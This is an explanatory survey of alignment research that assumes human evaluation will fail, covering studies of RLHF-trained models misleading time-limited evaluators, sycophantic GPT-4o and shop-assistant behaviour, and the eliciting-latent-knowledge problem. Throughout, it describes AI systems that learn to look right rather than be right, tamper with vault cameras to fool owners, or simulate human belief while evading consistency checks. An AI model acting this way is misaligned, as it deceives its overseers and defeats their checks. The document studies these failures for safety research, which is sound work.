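# Alignment agendas built on the assumption that human evaluation will fail

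## What it means for human evaluation to fail, and which agendas plan for it

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Most current training methods rely at some point on a person reading an answer or running a program and judging whether it is good. Several research agendas are based on the expectation that such judgments will stop working because AI systems will produce proofs, code and plans that nobody can assess. The main ones are eliciting latent knowledge, weak-to-strong generalization, easy-to-hard generalization, process supervision and auditing by interpretability. All of them are attempts to find a way to trust a system whose outputs people cannot judge, but they differ in which human judgments they still rely on.

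These agendas plan for *evaluator failure*, in which a person judging an AI output confidently reaches the wrong verdict or cannot reach one. To show that a verdict is wrong, researchers need *ground truth*, the correct answer known independently of the judge or model being tested. This makes evaluator failure awkward to study, because experimenters must already know the answers to questions that their evaluators fail to judge correctly.

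### Training from human feedback

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People look at two outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give any output a score $r$. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

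$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

so a wider gap in score stands for a more dependable preference. The developers then adjust the language model, over many rounds, so that its outputs score higher.

That loop does not measure correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how well it scores with a reward model that imitates such approval. Training raises the score, and correctness should rise with it as long as people approve of what is correct. When people also approve of incorrect outputs, an output that merely looks right can score as well as one that is right. If looking right is easier, training will favour it, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

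### Why judges fail

The familiar cause of failure in human evaluation is that evaluators lack skill or time. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people assessing language-model output, evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and complained of overwhelming cognitive load. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) point out another cause in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*: people often misunderstand how an environment behaves, and their feedback reflects that misunderstanding.

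Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly annotators hold their judgments. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI responses. On a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they had to justify the choice. They noticed 9% of the swaps. This suggests that participants had little basis for many of their first choices, though it doesn't show that those choices were wrong, and real annotation pipelines don't swap answers. The same participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

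Bad labels can also be hard to notice downstream. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels before training a reward model, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels flipped, which leaves no information in them, picking the top-scoring response out of as many as 64 worked no better than picking at random. The corrupted reward model's own scores still climbed as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching them would have seen steady progress. (Wu's yardstick for real progress was a reward model trained on the unflipped labels, the ones participants agreed with barely more often than chance. Ground truth is thin here too.)

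Some evaluations fail because the judge cannot see the decisive facts, however capable the judge is. A shopper who can see only a product's price cannot tell whether an assistant is describing its features accurately. Similarly, in the best-known thought experiment about eliciting latent knowledge, an AI guards a vault whose owner sees only the camera footage.

The remaining cause is optimisation, since training can produce outputs that are shaped to persuade. Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of the errors in ordinary work. Training a model to win that evaluator's approval selects for the errors the evaluator misses, so the 90% rate no longer predicts how many of the model's errors will be caught. More time helps evaluators who are rushed, and better instruments help those who cannot see the facts, but both help against optimised outputs only until training produces outputs that exploit the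 remaining weaknesses.

### An experiment on misled evaluators

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to test whether standard RLHF produces persuasive errors even when nobody intends it. In the reading task, a model was given a question about a long passage (about 5,000 tokens, or word-pieces), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test in the benchmark, an average of 34 per problem. For the reading questions, three to five people working without a time limit decided the correct answer, so the ground truth still depended on human judgment.

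Both models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even at the time. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on answers and arguments from an earlier study, and the other learned general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' replies. For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train on, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose two because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

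The evaluators were 35 people hired through Upwork, who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, and 10 computing and electronics students with Python experience. They had three minutes for each reading question, far too little to read the whole passage, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct verdicts.

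| Setting | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. In the first reading setting, the evaluators' accuracy on a two-way question ended up below chance. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. The later arguments contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions, while the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded true correctness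 instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

They also tried to catch the misleading outputs with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. The technique had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

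### What later work found

The 2024 result has not held up well as evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found in the code that the reward model was never given the story that the questions were about. The model in training received only the story's opening, and by GPT-4o's estimate 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. A model without that information cannot learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except persuasion. When they re-ran training in the general-reward setting, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

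With the full story restored, a newer model, and reasoning before the answer, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. The paper attributes the whole effect in that setting to the missing text, but its own check doesn't fully support this. When the text was removed again and the newer model and prompts were kept, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or prompts was therefore enough to remove the pattern, which makes the original finding look fragile for a somewhat different reason than the missing text.

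Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming task they found milder flaws of the same sort, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators cannot check long texts either, though the 2024 paper doesn't mention this. The table above still records how often people accepted those outputs, but it can no longer be used to estimate how often well-built RLHF would produce them.

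The critics do not dispute the incentive, and they note that it has already shown up in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired annotators. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. One of the changes was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the changes had weakened the main signal "holding sycophancy in check".

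*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a simulated shop in which the assistant may see a product's features but the customer sees only the price. After Llama-3-8b, a small open model, was trained for immediate customer satisfaction, it claimed far more often that a product had the feature the customer wanted. The share of answers making this claim rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model had no information about the feature, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when its information showed the feature was missing. Another language model classified the answers, so the figures depend on that classifier. *RLHS* (2025) found that training on immediate feedback made customers happier at the time, but led to lower ratings in hindsight, than training on simulated hindsight did.

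Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate what the model believed. They concluded that training had weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it had distorted the beliefs themselves. If they are right, the model still contained the accurate information, which is the premise of eliciting latent knowledge.

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for some caution about this whole literature, arguing that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in models are too weak to base safety decisions on. Fluri co-wrote both that paper and the critique.

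### Four points where human judgment enters

A method can depend on human judgment in four places: the training labels, the definition of the target, the choice among methods, and the acceptance of the result. It can drop human judgment in one of these and still depend on it in another.

If a shop owner who cannot judge her accountant's work marked old entries right or wrong to teach a trainee, she would be supplying training labels, and the trainee would learn her mistakes. She defines the target when she decides what she wants from the accounts, such as the lowest lawful tax bill or a picture of the business that a bank will believe. Since she can't check the books, she hires an auditor, and picking one firm over another is a choice among methods. Deciding whether to sign the audit report when it arrives is acceptance.

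Someone who hires an auditor no longer has to judge the bookkeeping, but she still relies on her own judgment for everything else, including the choice of auditor. That choice is probably easier than checking ledgers, because she can ask about licences and talk to former clients. But a licence is informative only because someone, at some point, could tell a good audit from a bad one.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

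Most of the agendas claim that their methods need only easier or narrower human judgments than the one people cannot make. This is weaker than claiming that a method needs no trusted human judgment at all, but it can still be very valuable if someone has tested the easier judgments too.

*Easy-to-hard generalization* means training a model on cases people can label reliably and then relying on it for cases they cannot. The method is meant to work without labels on the hard cases, but it explicitly requires correct labels on the easy ones.

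*Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a stronger model, trained on a weaker supervisor's labels, performs better than the supervisor. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2023 as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They hoped the stronger model could learn from labels that contain errors, though the labels would still need to be partly correct.

*Process supervision* rewards each step of a model's reasoning, while *outcome supervision* rewards only the final answer. Proponents of process supervision hope that nobody will have to judge a long argument as a whole, or trust an answer because it came out right. People, or a model trained on their verdicts, still have to judge the individual steps, which proponents claim is easier.

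*Interpretability* is the study of what a model's internal activations and computations represent. Auditors use it to look for flaws that a model's outputs do not reveal, hoping to rely less on judging outputs. They then have to judge whether they have read the internals correctly, and they usually claim that interpretability adds evidence, which is again a weak claim.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, posed it in 2021. Its researchers assumed they would have human labels for questions people can answer, and sought a training method that yields honest answers to the rest. They therefore made only the weak claim about labels, but they set a much more demanding standard of success, because they wanted the method to work even in the worst case.

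*Unsupervised elicitation* draws a concept such as truth out of a model without any labelled examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) claims to elicit skills "without any supervision" and so bypass the limits of human supervision. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other, then trains the model on them. The claim is accurate for training labels, but people still wrote the description of each task, including the one for a chat assistant, which named helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as the target. They also supplied the rule for what counts as a contradiction, and they judged the method a success by comparing its answers with benchmark labels.

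In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard generalization. They scored every method against ground truth on held-out questions, and they acknowledge that this ground truth would not be available for real tasks beyond human capability.

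## The theoretical case that human-labelled training cannot guarantee honest answers

A model can correctly answer every question that people can check and still give false answers to the rest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues that careful human labelling does not rule this out. The report, which the Alignment Research Center published in December 2021, contains no experiments. Its method is to propose a way of training a model, look for any conceivable situation in which that training would produce a dishonest model, and then try to repair the proposal.

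### The SmartVault

The running example is the SmartVault, an AI-guarded vault that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it herself.

The core of the AI system that operates it is the *predictor*, a model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. A reward model learns from people's ratings of predicted footage, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage the reward model scores highest. Nobody has to understand the actions, and many are far too complicated to follow.

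Very different events can produce the same footage. The screen shows a diamond both after a plan that stops the thief and after one in which the thief leaves a convincing fake, so people give both plans the same rating. The search will find tampering if that is easier to find than real protection.

Adding more cameras or sending someone to look would help. Christiano and colleagues favour such precautions but don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find plans that defeat both the extra sensors and the human inspector. They would also rather not leave owners in a permanent contest with their own security systems.

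*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes getting the answer from the predictor instead. If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must reflect the tampering, since otherwise it would predict an empty pedestal. Information that a model uses but does not output is its *latent knowledge*. An honest "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is enough for the owner to reject a plan, even if she has no idea how the theft would work. The paper considers only plain questions like this one, whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew the facts.

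A *reporter* is meant to provide the answer. It is a part of the model that shares the predictor's internal calculations and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. The obvious way to train it is easy-to-hard generalization, which means training it on easy cases and relying on it to generalize to hard ones. The easy cases come from a weak AI operating the vault, because people can follow everything it does.

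### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To work out what the reporter might learn, the authors assume that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayes nets. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of how the parts of a situation affect one another. Each node stands for something that can vary, such as whether a thief is in the building, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Every node has a probability for each of its values, given the values of its parents (the nodes that point to it). Multiplying these gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

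$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

*Inference* means fixing the nodes one has observed and working out how likely the others are. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance of a theft, that a thief has a 1% chance of faking the footage, and that the camera otherwise shows the truth. She then sees a diamond on the screen. The probability of a theft with faked footage is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and the probability of no theft is 0.9, so the chance of a theft is now 0.001/0.901, or about 0.1%. Her reasoning is sound given her beliefs, but the predictor may represent what the complicated actions actually do, and the chance of a theft in its net can then be near 100% for the same footage.

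The desired reporter is the *direct translator*, which reads the predictor's nodes and converts them into human terms. If the predictor has a node for what occupies each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether that counts as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The worrying alternative is the *human simulator*, which uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

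| Situation | Truth: is the diamond there? | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault works and the camera shows the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | Yes | No | Yes |

A careful training set contains only situations like those in the top two rows, because people cannot label the bottom one correctly. The two reporters give the same answers on such a set, so they have the same *loss*, the measure of disagreement with the labels that training tries to reduce. More labels of the same kind would not separate them. Which reporter training produces depends on the procedure's *inductive bias*, its tendency to arrive at one solution rather than another when both fit the data. If it arrives at the human simulator, the search will again favour tampering that fools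 people, and the reporter will confirm that all is well.

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, but most of the unwanted ones are too contrived to worry about. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets aside a reporter that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana", because ordinary training methods would probably avoid it. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because it imitates the process that produced the labels, in which people watched videos and drew conclusions.

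### What a few wrong labels do

Suppose the labels are no longer perfect. People label 10,000 videos and make 20 confident mistakes, all of a kind that someone who understood those people could predict. The human simulator reproduces the mistakes and so matches every label, while the direct translator gives the true answer each time and is marked wrong on 20 videos, an error rate of 0.2%. If training can reach both reporters, it favours the simulator.

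Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a simpler example, in which someone tries to teach a language model to tell the truth by marking a list of answers right or wrong. If one of the marks is mistaken, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits the whole list, but the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" does.

Even accidents can push training in this direction, as Yudkowsky had pointed out by 2016 in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. In his example, an AI must learn to put a strawberry on a pedestal. One person places objects there, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. One day she slips on a banana peel and presses the button for a scarf. Neither strawberries nor her beliefs explain that label, but a model that includes the state of the control-room floor can. Yudkowsky argues more generally that later events in a causal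 chain carry the influence of everything earlier, so whatever makes the button go down will always predict the labels at least as well as the presence of a strawberry. He adds that the problem could appear late, since a system might learn about strawberries first and about the person labelling them only when it becomes more capable.

Christiano and colleagues are less worried about mistakes, which they think developers can reduce or tolerate. If training needs 10,000 examples to produce the direct translator, it can tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. (The 20 mistakes above come to 1 in 500.) If it needs a billion examples, the rate must be around one in a billion. They think even that might be achievable. Training could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is clearly better, so that an unsure labeller does no harm. An AI critic could point out how a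 labeller might be wrong, so that she withholds more doubtful verdicts. Developers could also look for the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter, and recheck or discard them.

These measures help only if something else in training favours the direct translator. If the critic persuades labellers to withhold 19 of their 20 mistaken verdicts, the translator is still charged with one more error than the human simulator, and if it catches all 20, the two reporters score equally. The authors therefore put inductive bias first. It is also unclear how strongly real training responds to a few errors. Wu's reward model lost little accuracy when a tenth of its labels were flipped, but unlike the mistakes that favour a human simulator, those flips followed no pattern that a model could learn.

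### Attempts to get better labels

The direct translator would gain an advantage if the training set included correctly labelled cases that fool people watching the vault. A trusted person could produce such cases by operating the vault by hand, trying to deceive the observers and then labelling what really happened. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator considers numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

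This rules out a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a person who patiently checks all 100 flaws. On the training set, that reporter would fail only where the predictor itself had missed the trick. The direct translator would fail there too, so no training example would distinguish the two. Later the SmartVault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The direct translator would report the tampering, but the other reporter would not, because the person it simulates would see nothing wrong.

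The natural fix is to teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor has learned. Researchers have proposed several ways for AI assistants to help people understand more than they could alone. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. In *iterated amplification*, a person with AI helpers breaks a hard question into parts small enough to check. The authors assume that these methods work as well as anyone could hope and that the assistants are honest about what they find. A person with such help could devise much subtler tricks and label them correctly.

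Their objection is that learning everything the predictor knows may cost the assistants too much. The predictor learned by *gradient descent*, which automatically adjusts a network's internal numbers to reduce its loss. The assistants have to reach the same knowledge through hypotheses, experiments and explanations that a person can follow. For a given fact, one of these routes may be far cheaper than the other. For instance, a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The researchers want a method that costs only slightly more than training an unsafe system, because developers may otherwise build the unsafe one. Within that budget, the predictor may know things that even well-assisted people do not.

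So debate and amplification can work perfectly without solving the problem. They improve the judge, but a reporter that simulates the improved judge fits every label the judge can supply and still misleads people about anything the judge doesn't understand. The weak point in this objection is its claim that assisted people can't keep up with the predictor using similar resources, which the authors call plausible but do not demonstrate. They accept that someone might show that people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can. If assisted people could keep up with similar resources, the simulator would miss nothing.

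If human science is too slow, gradient descent might improve the human world model directly, which is the idea behind *imitative generalization*. A computer searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net, estimates how well people would predict the footage if they adopted each one, and keeps the best. People could then use the improved net to operate the vault and label the results. The hope is that they would have everything the predictor has learned, in a form they can use, for about the same amount of computation.

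The counterexample to this is *ontology mismatch*. A model's ontology is the set of things it uses to describe the world, and the best predictive model may not include "diamond" or "robber" in its ontology. It may describe only atoms, or forecast what societies do from patterns in the spread of ideas without representing what any individual believes. The authors worry most about messier cases, in which the model uses nothing that a person would recognise as a concept. The model could also keep the familiar labels while their meaning changes, which might be worse if nobody noticed. People who adopted such a model could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement of the work by the Alignment Research Center, describes the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core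 difficulty.

Christiano and colleagues think it may be possible to find the mapping. They imagine aliens giving us the program that runs our universe as a simulation. Discovering its rules by ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but by examining the program, people might find in a few years which parts of it correspond to tables and people. The right answer might seem obvious once they had it. Christiano and colleagues still want to know how people would recognise the right answer for any model they might receive. Without a way to do this, a search for a mapping that satisfies people could again return the human simulator.

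### Attempts to penalise the human simulator

Since both reporters can give the same answers, the remaining hope is to tell them apart by how they produce them. A *regularizer* adds a penalty to the loss for some feature of a model's workings:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{error rate} + \lambda \times \text{penalty}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When the labels are perfect, any difference in the penalty determines whether the direct translator wins. With 20 mistakes in 10,000 labels, it wins only if its weighted penalty is lower by more than 0.002. The authors tried five kinds of penalty.

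Penalising complexity should favour the direct translator over the human simulator only until the predictor's model of the world becomes too complex. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The human model has a fixed size, but the predictor's has no obvious limit. If the predictor represents the world as molecules, then atoms, then fields, the definition of "a person in the room" keeps getting longer, and eventually simulating a person is simpler.

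One worked example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by a few simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or stay still. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. A description of how the objects behave grows more slowly, so for large enough objects the human simulator is the shorter program. It may be shorter still if the predictor forecasts human behaviour, because the predictor then already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse.

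Direct translation may not take less computation time than simulating a person. Simulation requires inference through a whole human world model, but reading off an answer also takes a long time if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes and the answer is spread across many of them. The direct translator does have one lasting advantage, which is that it can reuse the results of inference the predictor has already done. This matters only if the training videos contain inference problems hard enough to slow the simulator down. Extreme ones, such as working out the content of an encrypted message, might be too hard for both reporters and so favour neither. The paper leaves open whether a cleverly chosen set of videos could make translation faster.

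**Upstream variables.** The predictor computes the footage last, after computing what happens in the vault. The human simulator needs the footage, so it depends on more of the predictor's computation than the direct translator, which reads the diamond's location directly. Training could penalize this extra dependence. Suppose a robber hides the theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the screen will rip.

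Sometimes, though, the predictor can determine what people will believe before it determines what is true. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, then decides whether to steal the diamond. A reporter that outputs "safe" as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so can answer once the camera is rigged. It is faster than the direct translator, but its answer is wrong if the robber then steals the diamond, which is exactly the situation the owner cares about.

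A direct translator works with only one predictor. It might tell whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether nodes 38 and 187 match, which would produce gibberish if those nodes meant something else. The human simulator needs only the footage, so it would work with almost any predictor. Training could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a suspect Chinese translator with a recording in Japanese or Klingon and seeing whether the "translation" is as fluent as before.

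A human simulator can pass this test by checking which predictor it is attached to and giving nonsense answers if it is the wrong one. To do that, it has to store a description of the right predictor, which incurs a large penalty if the predictor is complicated. But a predictor based on physics might apply a few simple laws to an enormous number of atoms. It would then have a short description but still have enough nodes to defeat the penalties for complexity and computation time. A real predictor would also need a long description of the starting state of the world, including people. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses doubt that this rescues the idea but leaves the question open.

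A human simulator's answers may look reasonable individually but inconsistent when compared across inputs. It might report tampering that a person could see, but deny it in an otherwise identical case where a person couldn't.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also describes a subtler sign of a human simulator. In its example, a plan involves repeatedly reading one memory location. The predictor gives this a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, while people, who don't see why it matters, give it 1%. Both put the chance of actually stopping the thief at 1%. The predictor therefore expects the footage to show a diamond about half the time, while people would expect this about 2% of the time. The direct translator reports tampering at 49% and a safe diamond at 1%, with no correlation between them. The human simulator starts from the predictor's expected footage and explains it as a person would,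 treating tampering and successful defence as equally likely whenever a diamond appears. It therefore reports about 25% for each and almost never both together. This strong negative correlation comes from the way people reason about footage, and training could penalise it.

A dishonest reporter could respond by simulating a person and then adjusting its answers until the suspicious correlations disappeared. To do this, it must know where human expectations are wrong, and running a huge predictor repeatedly to find out would be slow. But a model only twice the size of the human model might reveal enough of the same errors. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human model, running the double-sized model would take almost no computation by comparison, and cheating could still take less computation than translating. The authors say this argument is far from watertight, and that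 some consistency check may yet make honesty the easiest strategy.

### Possible failure and likely failure

Under the argument's rules, a single conceivable case in which a method fails is enough to reject it, however improbable the case. The argument therefore shows that training on human labels can fail, but not how often it would or which reporter a real network learns.

The most obvious objection is that neither people nor neural networks reason with Bayes nets. The authors agree, but they expect real systems to use something similar at least some of the time, and they find it hard to see why a method that works on messy real systems would fail on this tidy one. They allow that messiness could delay the problem. A method that fails on tidy predictors with more than a billion parameters might keep working on realistic ones until they reach a trillion parameters.

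Optimists reply that training may tend to produce direct translation anyway. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so using that result may be the most natural way to answer a question about it. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible at first sight. They also accept that large language models might use mostly human concepts, which would keep translation short and remove the counterexample to the complexity penalty. Other optimists expect to avoid the problem by using weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check, to solve alignment for stronger ones. Christiano and colleagues worry that, under both hopes, a method could work on human-level systems and fail soon afterwards, with little warning and little time to replace it. That possibility is a good reason to want a method that works in the worst case, but it isn't evidence that the worst case is probable.

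They are more hopeful about practice than about theory. With a powerful system and no time to prepare, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject any plan if even one reported tampering. They think this could plausibly work in straightforward cases, but expect it to fail almost certainly for large models that do their own learning or planning internally, because knowledge could sit in an inner model that the reporter was never trained to translate.

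Even the direct translator might not be enough. *Eliciting latent knowledge* aims only for an honest report of what the predictor has worked out, and the predictor can fail to work out something that matters. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers plans from which one could in principle work out where the diamond ends up. Under some reasonable predictor designs, the answer to whether the diamond is in the vault would still be "yes" wherever the diamond really was.

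In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year, enough to change the picture of the problem. His co-authors' views differed. The group had first thought the hard part was finding any penalty that favoured the direct translator. By the time they published, they had several penalties that could deal with the simplest version of the human simulator, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental obstacle existed.

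They then invited other people to submit proposals in a contest the following January and February. It drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that the organisers had not seen, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* addresses further proposals, based on the hope that extra sensors or experiments, perhaps designed with an AI's help, would expose tampering that the first camera missed, or that hidden tampering resembles the visible kind closely enough for a model trained on visible cases to recognise it. The post gives one or two counterexamples to each proposal and, like the 2021 report, covers only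 whether a method could fail.

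## Where proposed solutions to eliciting latent knowledge rely on human judgment

Even if one of the penalties for the human simulator works and training always produces a direct translator, people must still choose its training questions, supply the labels, and decide what to ask about a plan before approving it. Most proposals for eliciting latent knowledge keep these human judgments and try to make them easy enough to trust.

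### Questions, labels and checks

The training scheme that Christiano and colleagues give in pseudocode relies on human judgment at two points. First, a human watches the footage and asks a question that she thinks has an unambiguous answer. Then she grades the reporter, penalising an answer only if an alternative is clearly better. If she rewarded exact matches with her own answers instead, an honest reporter would lose points whenever it failed to copy one of her arbitrary habits.

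Probabilities are a problem for this lenient grading. If the diamond stays put, a reporter that gave it a 10% chance of staying was not clearly wrong, since unlikely things do happen. The proposal therefore has the reporter describe one definite version of events at a time, drawn from those the predictor considers possible. People can then estimate how likely a theft is by drawing many versions and counting the thefts.

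The labeller's main task is to know when she is sure, perhaps with no more than one mistake in a billion labels. Christiano and colleagues write that this level of confidence "does not seem extraordinary", but they do not report testing it. Wu's annotators rarely noticed that someone had swapped their choices, which is discouraging, although they were comparing AI responses rather than looking for a diamond.

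She also has to interpret patterns across many answers. If the reporter's claims about tampering and successful defence are oddly correlated, she must decide whether the reporter is reasoning from a false picture or the world really behaves that way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* suggests that some false story will probably survive any checks a person can apply, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. A solution would then probably have to rely on training's inductive bias to choose among the stories that remain.

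### Narrow elicitation

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also keeps the judgments easy by limiting the questions. *Narrow elicitation* covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. So the reporter doesn't have to teach people new science or settle borderline cases.

The reporter does have to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the alternatives. If a predicted video shows healthy people, the ordinary explanation is that the people are healthy and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors trained to look happy, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, the scene looks normal only because someone worked to make it look normal. The reporter can leave out how the trick works, and can even attribute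 the result to chance, as long as it doesn't endorse the ordinary explanation.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI models the world as constantly changing fields, and its owner asks whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the AI should say yes, even though its model contains no lasting object. If someone has swapped the chair for an identical one, "nothing has happened to it" is plainly false. It's also false if someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time, whether or not philosophers would call it the same chair.

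In another example, Alice asks Bob for a random number while tiny machines in his brain influence his choice. "Randomness" is an acceptable explanation because people have no better account of how anyone picks a number. But if a machine makes Bob answer "Paris" when Alice asks for the capital of France, saying that he learned the answer at school is wrong.

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that answers of this kind are enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can postpone the hard questions about what they want. The AI does not have to decide whether someone in a strange condition still counts as alive or healthy, because if that is unclear, something has already gone wrong.

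### Where the information about values comes from

Some readers of the 2021 work objected to any method that extends human concepts beyond the cases people can label. Suppose a method never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and always answers at least one question beyond its training set correctly. Its users could add the new answers to the training set and run it again. Repeating this would eventually produce a system that correctly applied human concepts to situations no human had considered. The system would have started from a finite list of answers to factual questions, so it is hard to see where the necessary information about human values would come from.

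In one example, a surgical robot returns a pet dog with its body mirror-reversed down to the molecules. The dog passes every examination, but it can't digest any food on Earth and soon starves. If the robot mirror-reversed a diamond, nobody would mind. Whether "healthy dog" or "diamond in the vault" still applies after such a change seems to depend on what people want from dogs and diamonds, and the labels don't record this.

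Defenders of the approach reply that the reporter could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases, letting a planner choose plans whose outcomes are clear. The critics respond that recognising when a concept has been stretched too far also takes knowledge of values. They looked for a proof that no such method can exist but did not find one.

Narrow elicitation can work in the dog example if the owner asks the right question. "Will the dog be able to eat?" and "Will it be alive next month?" both have clear answers that expose the plan. But an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules might ask only whether the dog is healthy. The method therefore relies on people to think of questions that cover what they care about, even when they can't foresee how a plan might go wrong.

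### Delegating to a future self

An AI that chooses between plans needs a way to judge how good their outcomes are. It can't just ask people directly, because they may not understand the outcomes, and "How good is this?" isn't a narrow question. Christiano and colleagues instead sketch a form of *indirect normativity*, which sets an AI's goals by describing a process for working out what is good.

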